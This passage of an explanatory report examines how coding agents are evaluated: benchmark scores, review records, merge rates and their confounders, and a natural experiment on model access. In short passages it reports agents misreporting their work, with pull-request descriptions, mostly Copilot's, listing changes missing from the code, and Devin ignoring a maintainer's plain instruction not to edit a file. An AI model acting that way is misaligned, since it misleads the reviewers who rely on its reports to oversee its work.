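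Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose prompt spells out which features to leave out, how to treat unusual inputs and exactly how fast the program must run. Short prompts are closer to how people often ask for help, but they are harder to grade fairly than detailed ones because people can disagree about what the agent should have guessed. An author can check whether an inference is reasonable by giving several developers the same prompt and counting how many make that inference.

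These are the scores that Cognition published with version 2.0, with each model at its best reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers):

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% |
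| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

These scores can't be compared with scores from earlier versions to measure change in the models, because extra blockers alone can lower a score. If an agent meets each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others, it clears all 7 blockers on 48% of tasks. With 43% more blockers, or 10 in total, the same agent clears them all on only 35%.

Small gaps within a version also call for some caution. For version 1.0, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available effort and reported the effort with the best average, so a model with more settings had more chances of a lucky average. The models also run in different harnesses. Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among those used on version 1.1, so a score reflects both the model and its harness.

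### Cognition's interest in the results

Besides Devin, Cognition sells SWE-2, one of the models in the table. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the September launch post, reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the Main set of FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 and at a much lower cost. The same post reports that SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A buyer who saw only the FrontierCode result would think the two models were much closer than Terminal-Bench 4 suggests.

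Among the eight models in the table, SWE-2 ranked third on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. Cognition may have chosen between versions of its model partly by their scores on the older benchmark, which would have given SWE-2 an advantage on those tasks. Or SWE-2 may just be weaker on larger changes. Either way, Cognition deserves credit for publishing a result that is unfavourable to its own model.

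Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them. This is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for bad tests and unfair criteria. Auditors found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the tasks. Cognition has offered to evaluate other companies' models, but a company that receives a score still can't check the rubric used to produce it. An outside auditor with confidential access to a random sample of tasks could check the rubrics without making the tasks public.

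Cognition's most specific claim about accuracy is also unclear. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (false passes) than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, which includes false failures as well as false passes.

These claims can differ widely. Suppose another benchmark produces 10 false passes and 10 false failures. If false failures stay the same, cutting false passes by 81% reduces total errors from 20 to 11.9, or by about 40%. For both claims to be true, false failures would also have to fall by 81%.

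The comparison also depends on what counts as a wrong patch. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* grades by tests alone, so it accepts working patches that no maintainer would want. Cognition based its figure on its own analysis of agents' runs, which required deciding whether such patches were errors.

### Checking the rubric against merge decisions

Lu and colleagues say maintainers would approve any pull request that satisfies their criteria. The launch post doesn't report a test of this, such as asking maintainers who hadn't seen the rubric whether they would merge the passing patches. The authors' expertise makes the claim plausible, but people who write down their standards in advance may leave out something that would bother them in a real patch, or insist on something they would overlook when busy.

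The rubrics may be stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's original pull request, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its audits often found subtle problems in the original code, including one security vulnerability, which it reported to the project. Correcting these problems improves the reference solution, but it also means that some changes the projects merged might fail the rubric.

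An easy first check for any rubric is to run it on pull requests that the project has already merged. If half of them score zero, the blockers describe code that the maintainers would like to see, so a zero doesn't mean they would refuse the patch. The maintainers can then decide which of the most frequently failed blockers they would hold up a merge for.

A fuller check needs a blinded review like METR's, with maintainers who didn't write the rubric. Suppose they read 100 of an agent's patches and would merge 30 of the 40 that passed the rubric and 6 of the 60 that failed. A patch that passed would then have a 75% chance of acceptance, compared with 10% for one that failed, so the rubric would be a useful filter.

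The rubric's pass rate of 40% would also be close to the true acceptance rate of 36%, although it got 16 of the 100 patches wrong. The team should compare the rubric with the tests alone. If 60 of the patches passed the tests and the maintainers would merge 35 of those, a patch that passes the tests has only a 58% chance of acceptance. Using the rubric would give reviewers 20 fewer patches to review, but the team would lose 5 that they would have merged.

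## Reading review comments and revision rounds

Rubrics and blinded reviews require extra work from maintainers. Ordinary code review already leaves a record of what reviewers objected to, how the contributor responded and who wrote the final version. This record is messier than a rubric score because the reviewers weren't writing for an evaluator.

### The AIDev dataset

Many studies of how projects review agents' work use AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe 932,791 pull requests that OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had opened by 1 August 2025. An earlier release, introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), had 456,535, so two papers that use AIDev may have quite different samples.

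For most of these requests, the dataset has only basic facts such as title, description, dates and outcome. It has full review records for 33,596 requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity). These records include the discussion, reviewers' verdicts, 19,450 comments on particular lines of code, commits and a timeline of events. Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 requests and Claude Code only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so an average over the whole set mostly describes Codex.

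AIDev identifies an agent's work by marks such as a bot account, a label or a note in the commit data. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) uses similar marks for a later collection, including branch names that start with `copilot/` and the signature "Generated with Claude Code". Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, but Claude Code and Codex requests, and most of Cursor's, appear under the account of the developer who ran the agent. If that developer removes the marks, the request looks human-written. GitHub also doesn't record any corrections the developer made before opening the request.

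Nachuma and Zibran (2026) point out in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that AIDev doesn't separate pull requests an agent opened on its own from those a person asked for. It also doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), its comparison set of about 6,600 human requests lacks detailed commit data. The agent requests with full records date from December 2024 to July 2025, so any figure for a particular agent describes a product that is now old.

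### Turning a discussion into findings and rounds

GitHub shows how many comments a pull request has, but several comments can describe one problem and others may describe none. For example, an agent's leap-year fix could receive seven comments even if its only error is getting the year 2000 wrong.

| Comment | How to count it |
|---|---|
| A test-coverage tool posts its report | Not a review comment |
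| A maintainer reports that 2000 comes out wrong | Finding 1, a blocker |
| A second maintainer reports that 2000 and 2400 fail | Same as finding 1 |
| An AI reviewer warns about years divisible by 400 | Same as finding 1 |
| A maintainer asks why the patch doesn't use the existing helper | Question |
| A maintainer tells the agent to add a test for 2000 | Finding 2, a non-blocker |
| A maintainer thanks the contributor | Not a finding |

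The seven comments contain two findings and a question. If the agent replies that the helper can't handle years before 1900, the question becomes a finding only when the maintainer asks for the helper anyway.

When you merge duplicate comments, noting who reported the problem first lets you compare human and automated reviewers later. Grading severity matters too, because otherwise ten remarks about spacing would count for more than one wrong interest payment. The rubric's division into blockers and non-blockers works well enough for this.

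Two people should label a sample separately before anyone labels the rest. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* when they sorted rejected pull requests by reason. After the first 50, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.55. They discussed the disagreements, revised the categories and labeled 50 more, which raised kappa to 0.91 across all 100.

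It can be hard to tell who wrote a review comment. Farrag leaves out comments by bots, comments by the request's own author, and comments addressed to an agent (such as "@copilot"), because telling a tool what to do isn't the same as reviewing its change. That suits a study of what reviewers talk about, but counting revision rounds requires those instructions, since maintainers often use them to ask for repairs. AI may also have written a comment posted from a human account. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39–46% of developers used AI to help generate review comments while keeping a person in the loop, and 13–23% let it generate them autonomously.

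If a reviewer asks for three things and the agent responds with five commits, that is still one revision round. Commits made before the first review don't count, nor do commits that only bring in other people's changes from the main branch.

The record for each round should also include who wrote the repair: the agent, the developer running it, the reviewer, or "can't tell". "Can't tell" will be common. In Farrag's data, 53% of the comments on agents' pull requests were on those a developer had opened under their own account, where the name on a commit may not show who wrote it.

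### What 717 pull requests showed

Peralta and colleagues classified pull requests in roughly this way for a study published in April 2026. They took closed agent pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, removed those reviewed only by bots, and sampled 717 of the remaining 9,799. Two people independently read each request's comments, check results and commits. These are the reasons they found for the 353 rejections in the sample, with the two most common agents shown separately.

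| Reason for the rejection | Devin (153) | Codex (113) | All five agents (353) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's change visibly failed | 24% | 48% | 36% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or inactive request | 45% | 17% | 31% |
| No visible reason | 31% | 35% | 33% |

A change counted as a visible failure if checks or tests failed, or if a reviewer reported that it didn't work. Only about a third of the rejections met that standard.

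The reasons for rejection also change how the agents compare. Maintainers rejected 46% of Devin's requests in the larger set and 29% of Codex's, but these records give no good reason to think that Devin wrote worse code. Multiplying each rejection rate by the share of rejections with visible failures gives 11% of requests for Devin and 14% for Codex. Even if every unexplained rejection was the agent's fault, the figures would be about 25% and 24%.

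The workflow category could include some agent failures. A maintainer might close an agent's request as "superseded" because she found it so poor that she wrote her own version. Or a developer might run an agent four times on the same task and keep the best attempt, leaving three "duplicates" that are weak evidence of the agent's ability.

Of the 364 merged requests, 288 (79.1%) had no visible revision after feedback. In 28, the agent alone made revisions after a reviewer gave feedback, and 20 were unclear. In the remaining 28, a reviewer added commits, usually to supply missing tests, correct the settings for automated checks or follow the project's conventions. For example, a reviewer on primer/view_components corrected one of Copilot's requests and then merged it. A merge count would include this request as Copilot's work, even though a person finished it.

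Nearly all the visible help went to Copilot and Devin. Reviewers gave feedback or added commits on 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and 25 of Devin's 107, but only 1 of Codex's 167. Codex may have needed less help, but a developer can also ask it for corrections before opening the pull request, and that review would not appear on GitHub.

Peralta and colleagues conclude that outcomes reflect the setting in which people use an agent as much as the code it writes. The evidence supports this conclusion, but they did not measure reviewers' effort. They count a pull request with reviewer commits the same way whether the reviewer corrected one line or spent an afternoon rewriting the code.

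### Why the number of comments misleads

Agents' code can draw more review comments on average than people's code without being worse. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same Python projects. Four of the five agents drew more comments on average than people did. The mean was 2.24 comments for agents' requests and 1.54 for people's, but the median was 1 for both. A few long discussions, including one with 90 comments, raised the agents' mean.

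The study uses Cliff's delta to measure the difference in comment counts between agent and human requests. Across all pairs of one agent request and one human request, delta is the share in which the agent's request has more comments minus the share in which it has fewer, so 0 means no tendency either way. The overall value was 0.137, which is negligible by the usual convention, but the agents differed considerably. Devin scored 0.365, a medium effect, while Codex scored −0.148, meaning its requests tended to draw fewer comments than human ones.

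Even for Devin, the count doesn't show what reviewers were discussing. They may have found faults, struggled with an unclear description, or liked the idea enough to suggest additions. The sample also contains only merged requests, so it leaves out any that reviewers criticised at length and then rejected.

Reading the comments tells you more than counting them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a pull request in which Devin had changed a file that the maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all", but Devin's next revision undid only part of the change, so the maintainer had to ask again. Both comments were about the same problem, which took two rounds because Devin didn't follow a plain instruction.

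A request with no comments may be faultless, or nobody may have looked at it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), nobody else reviewed or commented on 79.0% of merged requests by people working with AI, or on 59.9% of those closed without merging. Zero comments should therefore count as "no findings" only if there is some sign that a person read the change, such as an approval, and as "no review" otherwise.

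Ehsani and colleagues modeled AIDev's 33,596 requests statistically and found that neither the number of review comments nor the amount of revision had a significant association with merging. Ignored requests probably help to explain this. The researchers also read rejected requests, and 228 of the 562 that were still accessible had received no meaningful human attention. The rejected group therefore includes many requests that nobody discussed and some that people argued over for weeks, and their effects on the association roughly cancel out.

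Ehsani and colleagues use "revisions" to mean the lines that developers added and deleted during review, so their result doesn't show that the number of rounds is irrelevant.

Failed checks were more informative. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. If a request with no failures has an 80% chance of merging (odds of 4 to 1), the chance would be about 77% with one failure and about 64% with five. The study looked only at checks on the last commit, so it can't distinguish an agent that breaks the build five times and fixes it each time from one that never breaks it.

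In Nachuma and Zibran's model, receiving at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging, and the number of commits added little once they accounted for review. They also read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. In 32, a reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent revised the code towards what the reviewer wanted. Maintainers merged 30 of these, but none of the ten requests with a disagreement about design. The categories partly depend on the outcome, since it's easier to see that revisions were heading towards acceptance once you know the maintainer accepted them. It still seems worth recording whether each round of revision resolved the problems that prompted it, which a count of commits can't show.

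### When the description doesn't match the code

Reviewers usually read a pull request's description before the code, and agents write most of these descriptions themselves. A description of the leap-year fix might list tests for 1900 and 2000 that aren't in the diff. Or it might mention only the leap-year function when the patch also rewrites the date parser. The omission is arguably worse, because a reviewer who trusts the description may not check the parser carefully.

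Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between descriptions and code changes in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev. Their score combines three checks: whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. They tested the score on 600 pull requests that people had labelled. About three quarters of those it flagged were mismatches, but it caught only 55% of all mismatches.

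The score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Differences between agents explain much of this gap.

| Agent | Requests flagged | Flagged requests accepted | Other requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

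Copilot accounts for more than half of the flagged requests, and maintainers accepted only eight of them. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged requests and 83% for the others, a gap that is still substantial but much smaller than 52 points.

In most of Copilot's mismatches, the description included changes that weren't in the code. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that at least some of the flagged pull requests were unfinished attempts. They argue that unreliable descriptions undermine trust, but rejections of empty changes don't test that claim, because a maintainer can't merge an empty change even if she trusts the agent.

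Mismatches were still linked to rejection after controls for the agent, task type and change size. It makes sense to read the diff more carefully when there is a mismatch, and to record unfinished work separately from misleading descriptions of finished work.

Flagged requests that did get merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. The paper describes the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request, but this is elapsed time, which includes periods such as weekends when a request is waiting and nobody is reviewing it.

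### Pull requests with only automated comments

Many projects also run software that posts review comments, from security scanners to AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, April 2026) compared agent pull requests that had line comments only from such tools with those that had line comments only from people. It reported merge rates of 45.20% (127 of 281) for the tool-only group and 68.37% (804 of 1,176) for the human-only group.

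The recommendation that projects keep human reviewers is sensible, but the comparison doesn't show that human review caused more merges. One problem is that it counts open requests as not merged, and 20% of the automated group was still open, compared with 10% of the human group. Among requests that had reached a decision, 56% of the automated group and 76% of the human group were merged.

People also choose what to review. A maintainer may skip a request that is obviously hopeless or that its author has abandoned, while a tool comments on it anyway. Some tools may comment mainly when they detect something suspicious. A security scanner was the most common tool among the rejected requests in the automated group, and a request with a security warning is presumably less likely to be good in the first place.

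The groups also depend on who left comments on lines of code. If a tool left a line comment and a maintainer then approved the change without adding one, the request would appear to count as automated-only even though a person had reviewed it. To measure the effect of human review, a project would have to randomly choose which requests get human reviewers.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to measure how useful the tools' comments were. They searched for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes and security holes, or with important ones, such as poor performance, and manually checked the matches. A request's signal ratio is the share of its comments that qualify:

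*signal ratio = (comments about serious or important problems) ÷ (all comments)*

In 59 of the 98 rejected requests in the automated group, the ratio was 30% or less. The authors conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to rejection. But they calculated the ratio only for rejected requests, and the merged ones might have had just as much noise. The measure can also miss useful comments, such as "The year 2000 comes out wrong", which reports a bug without alarming words.

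A better measure is the share of comments that reviewers judge correct or that lead to a change. The paper cites an earlier study in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of automated ones, depending on the tool. Useless comments still take time, since 89% of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* check whether AI comments on the requests they review are valid.

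### What happens when reviewers run short of time

Of the 239 respondents surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% said their projects had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this inside one software company. The company supplied the data, but none of its employees worked on the analysis.

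In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. He and colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the number of pull requests per developer had nearly doubled.

Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers reviewed more requests than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat.

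Perhaps the comments that disappeared were mostly about small things, or the automated reviewers caught what people no longer did. The damage may also take longer to appear, because duplicated or confusing code rarely leads anyone to revert a change within months. The study can't show whether any of these explanations is right. Even if the revert rate stays flat, a company that merges twice as many changes will have about twice as many reverts.

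The researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, which gives fairly strong evidence that AI raised output. The changes in review are a trend at one company, where conditions favoured AI because engineers could use the tools without limits.

Review comments became scarcer because reviewers were busy, so a team that saw fewer comments on its agent's work in 2026 than in 2025 might wrongly conclude that the agent had improved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across 224 organisations. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for both AI and non-AI requests, and the non-AI rate dropped to about the level of the AI rate. It therefore helps to compare an agent's requests with human requests from the same project and months, and to check how many requests each reviewer was handling.

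Raw totals can hide the decline. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at He's company, so the total could have gone up while people wrote fewer.

GitHub's timestamps don't show how long anyone spent reading, so reviewers need to log their minutes, at least for a sample of requests.

### Two merged changes

Suppose the date library's maintainers merge two of an agent's changes in the same week. The first is a correct leap-year fix, which one maintainer reads for 6 minutes and merges without comment. The second adds a function that counts the days between two dates, and it takes four revision rounds.

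| Round | What the reviewer found | Who wrote the repair | Reviewer's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The count leaves out 29 February (blocker) | Agent | 20 |
| 2 | It still does when the dates span the year 2000 (blocker) | Agent | 15 |
| 3 | The repair fails again, and the function should use an existing helper (blockers) | Reviewer | 40 |
| 4 | The tests and documentation describe the old version (non-blocker) | Reviewer | 25 |

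The record contains three distinct findings, because the missing leap day appears in each of the first three rounds but counts as one fault. The agent tried to fix it twice and failed both times. The reviewer wrote 48 of the 60 lines in the final version.

Both changes pass their tests and are merged, so the agent succeeded twice by those two measures. If the maintainer could have written the first change herself in 15 minutes and the second in 60, the agent saved her 9 minutes on the first but added 40 minutes to her work on the second.

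After four rounds, the day-counting function may be the more carefully checked of the two, so the number of rounds doesn't mean it is bad now. It was also a harder task, and a new human contributor might have needed several rounds too, so a fair comparison would use human requests of similar difficulty.

The maintainer could have closed the second request after the first round and written the function herself, which would have taken 80 minutes in total instead of 100. The agent's record would then show one merge and one rejection, even though its first draft was the same.

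## Interpreting merge rates

Many comparisons of coding agents on real projects rely on the merge rate because a script can count merges in seconds, while reading reviews takes hours.

Ehsani and colleagues calculated merge rates for the AIDev requests with full records, which date mostly from 2025. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a subset of the same data in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*. They kept only closed requests from repositories with permissive licences, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them.

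| Agent | All requests | Merge rate | Requests in the subset | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 139 | 71.9% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 2,252 | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 2,194 | 68.0% |

On the full set, Codex's merge rate is almost twice Copilot's. On the subset, the gap between the highest and lowest merge rates shrinks from 40 percentage points to 16, and Copilot overtakes Devin. The subset keeps 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's, so the ranking depends heavily on which requests are counted. Both sets of figures describe old versions of these agents.

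### The mix of tasks

Projects accept some kinds of change more readily than others. Across the five agents, Ehsani and colleagues found merge rates of 84% for documentation and 64% for bug fixes. Suppose two agents match those rates exactly, but one does mostly documentation and the other mostly fixes:

- With 80% documentation, the merge rate is 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 64 = 80%.
- With 20% documentation, it is 0.2 × 84 + 0.8 × 64 = 68%.

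The first agent leads by 12 points without being any better at either type of task.

Task mix doesn't explain the real gap between Codex and Copilot, though. Here are their three largest categories in common, from Ehsani and colleagues' data:

| Task | Share of Codex's requests | Codex merge rate | Share of Copilot's requests | Copilot merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 46% | 81% | 33% | 38% |
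| Bug fixes | 20% | 82% | 40% | 42% |
| Documentation | 12% | 92% | 9% | 61% |

If Copilot had the same mix of task types as Codex but kept its own merge rate on each type, its overall merge rate would still be about 43%. Copilot did more bug fixes, but its merge rate on fixes was no worse than on new features.

Splitting the data by task also leaves small groups. Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents on one type of task at a time, and only 6 of the 64 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Code had the highest merge rate on documentation, 92.3%, but that rate is based on only about 13 pull requests.

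### Discarded attempts and open requests

A merge rate counts only attempts that became pull requests. Suppose two agents each solve 50 of 100 tasks. The first opens a pull request for every attempt, so its merge rate is 50%. Developers check the second agent's work before opening pull requests and discard 40 of the 50 failures, so projects merge 50 of its 60 requests, or 83%.

Codex's merge rate may be higher than Copilot's partly because Codex users can check and correct a change before they open a pull request, while some of Copilot's pull requests were apparently unfinished attempts. The AIDev dataset doesn't include discarded work, so it can't show how large this effect is.

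Requests that are still open also make merge rates harder to interpret. Nachuma and Zibran found that 6.9% of the agent requests were open when AIDev's builders collected them, and the share was noticeably higher for Copilot. The overall merge rates count these as not merged. If an agent has 100 requests, of which 43 are merged, 37 closed and 20 still open, its merge rate is 43% of all requests but 54% of those with a decision. Once the open requests are decided, the overall rate could be anything from 43% to 63%.

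*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that the last closing event in its data came less than four hours after the last pull request was opened, so some requests had hardly any time to get a decision. To avoid this problem, you can count merges within a fixed window, such as seven days after opening, and leave out any request that you couldn't follow for that long.

An agent's merge rate also depends on the dates chosen. Devin's rose from roughly 60% to 80% over the 32 weeks that Pinna and colleagues studied. When they used only the 11 weeks with data on every agent, Devin's average was 68.0%, level with Copilot's.

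A different sample of projects can change the result even more. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a merge rate of 83.8% for 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 projects. That is 25 percentage points higher than Claude Code's rate in AIDev, and slightly higher than Codex's.

### Repositories and developers

Pooling requests from different agents and projects can reverse a comparison. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) compares the merge rates of agents' requests with and without a human co-author credited in the commits. With a co-author, the merge rate was 41 points higher for Copilot's requests and 34 points higher for Devin's, while the other three agents showed little difference. But when the requests from all five agents were pooled, the merge rate was 53.8% with a co-author and 79.8% without.

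This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens here because Codex supplied 65% of the requests, had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author. The requests without a co-author were therefore mostly Codex's.

The advantage of co-authored requests within agents doesn't show that co-authors help either. Comparing requests within the same repository reduced Devin's gap in merge rate to 1.6 percentage points. Also excluding requests with a single commit reduced Copilot's gap to 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

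Repositories differ a lot in how readily they accept agents' work. Russo compared agent and human requests in the same 280 repositories with a multilevel model, which separates differences between repositories from differences among requests in one repository. Differences between repositories accounted for 27% of the variation in whether agents' requests were rejected, compared with 13% for people's requests.

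These percentages imply that a repository one standard deviation stricter than average has about three times the usual odds of rejecting an agent's request, and twice the usual odds of rejecting a person's. If an average repository rejects 20% of agents' requests, the stricter one would reject about 43%, and one that is one standard deviation more lenient would reject about 8%. An agent that is popular in lenient repositories would therefore have a high merge rate even if its code were ordinary. The model can't distinguish a strict repository from one that receives worse requests.

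Merge rates also depend on who runs the agent. In Russo's comparison, repository owners or members launched 43.8% of the agent pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, made before coding agents existed, in which an author's earlier contact with a project and ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. Skilled developers may also write better instructions and notice more of an agent's mistakes before they open a pull request.

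### What a merge certifies

A merge means that an account with permission to change the project accepted the code. That account may belong to a maintainer who read every line, the developer who ran the agent, or a bot that merges anything that passes the checks. Any of the three could merge the leap-year patch `year != 1900`.

Russo found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev took no more than six minutes to merge. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes is enough to read a small change, and the developer may have read it before opening the request, but it gives others little chance to object.

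A merge is also weak evidence of the code's later quality, according to a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes cited in *Merged, Not Measured*. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a confirmed follow-up fix within 30 days.

### How much agent work goes in unreviewed

Published figures on unreviewed agent work seem to conflict. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. That share then fell, and by early 2026 it was close to the share for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

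The dates explain part of the difference. Duma and colleagues used the AIDev requests, which end in July 2025. The figure in Agarwal's sample was also high then, and most of its fall came later.

The two studies also measured different things. Duma and colleagues included requests that projects never merged, and they counted reviews by AI tools. They found that 61.4% of requests had no recorded review and another 22.7% were reviewed only by AI tools, so 84% had no recorded human involvement. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore understate the share without human review when they cite it as 61.4%. Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged requests and only human reviews, in a different collection of projects, so their figure of about 14% does not show a fall from 61.4%.

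The lack of review isn't specific to agents either. In repositories where Duma and colleagues had requests from both agents and people, 69.9% of the agents' requests and 69.2% of the people's had no recorded human involvement. Maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

It isn't clear how independent the newer reviews are. For 40.1% of agent requests in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the only person who examined the request was the developer who had run the agent. The comparable figure for human requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether you count that developer as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues cite another team's finding that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents.

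Self-merging was still very common in mid-2026 among one group of Claude Code users. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) checked 2,019 of their pull requests from May to July. The developers had merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. About two thirds of the group's pull requests were in the developers' own repositories, where there may be nobody else to ask for a review.

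### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Hua mainly asked whether developers get more work merged when they have a model that scores higher on benchmarks. Pooled merge rates can't show this. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, 91.7% of requests that named Claude Opus 4.8 were merged, compared with 89.2% of those that named Claude Fable 5, although Fable scores higher on SWE-Bench Pro. When requests were compared within the same developer and repository, the gap shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

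A US export control directive unintentionally created a better comparison. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all customers three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, and access returned on 1 July. Most of Fable's users moved to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro against Fable's 80.0%. Many of that benchmark's tasks are faulty, so the 10.8-point lead is only a rough measure of the difference in ability.

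Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model. Hua used this line to find 297 developers who had used Fable in its first three days and, as controls, 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 around that time and never used Fable. Among the Fable users' pull requests that carried this line, the share naming Fable fell from 82.3% before the suspension to 0.9% during it, then rose to 26.9%.

The study uses difference-in-differences. Suppose the Fable users' merge rate is 93% when they have the model and 91% when they don't. The 2-point drop might come from losing Fable, or from something that affected everyone, such as a holiday. If the controls' rate drops by 0.5 points over the same period, you subtract that and attribute the other 1.5 points to losing Fable. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost access.

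Hua's model does this for individual pull requests:

*Y = α + γ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + ε*

*Y* is 1 if the request merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. Each developer has their own *α*, which accounts for lasting differences between people, and each calendar day has its own *γ*, which accounts for changes that affect everyone. *P0*, *P1* and *P3* equal 1 for Fable users' requests from before the release, the first three days of access, and after access returned, respectively. The suspension period is the baseline, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The effect of having Fable is the average of *β₁* and *β₃*.

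That effect was +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers didn't always use Fable when they could, so Hua also estimated the effect per request that used it, which was +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

*β₀* is a check on the method. Nobody had Fable before its release or during the suspension, so the difference between those periods should be close to zero. The measured difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the effect the study was meant to detect. An estimate of +1.4 is therefore well within the noise.

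Hua then looked at five upgrades between April and September 2026, such as the one from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced. Hua compared 1,208 developers' requests from the week before each release with their requests from the week after. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points on average (−1.9 to +0.2). These developers chose to switch, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the suspension, although the estimate is more precise.

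### Could the study have detected a better model?

The merge rate had little room to rise, because over 90% of the Fable users' requests merged whichever model they had. Some requests fail because they are duplicates or the developer drops the idea, and a better model wouldn't get those merged. The suspension data can't rule out a gain of 4.3 points, the top of the confidence interval. About 8% of requests didn't merge within seven days during the suspension, so a gain of that size would mean that Fable cut that share roughly in half. The upgrade data leave less room for an improvement, because the top of that interval is only 0.2 points.

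Hua replies that other measures had room to improve but didn't. About three quarters of requests merged within an hour, and the estimated change in that share was zero in both analyses, give or take 5.8 percentage points for access to Fable and about 1.9 for the upgrades. Among developers with at least one unmerged request before an upgrade, those who switched did no better than those who didn't, though this estimate is very imprecise.

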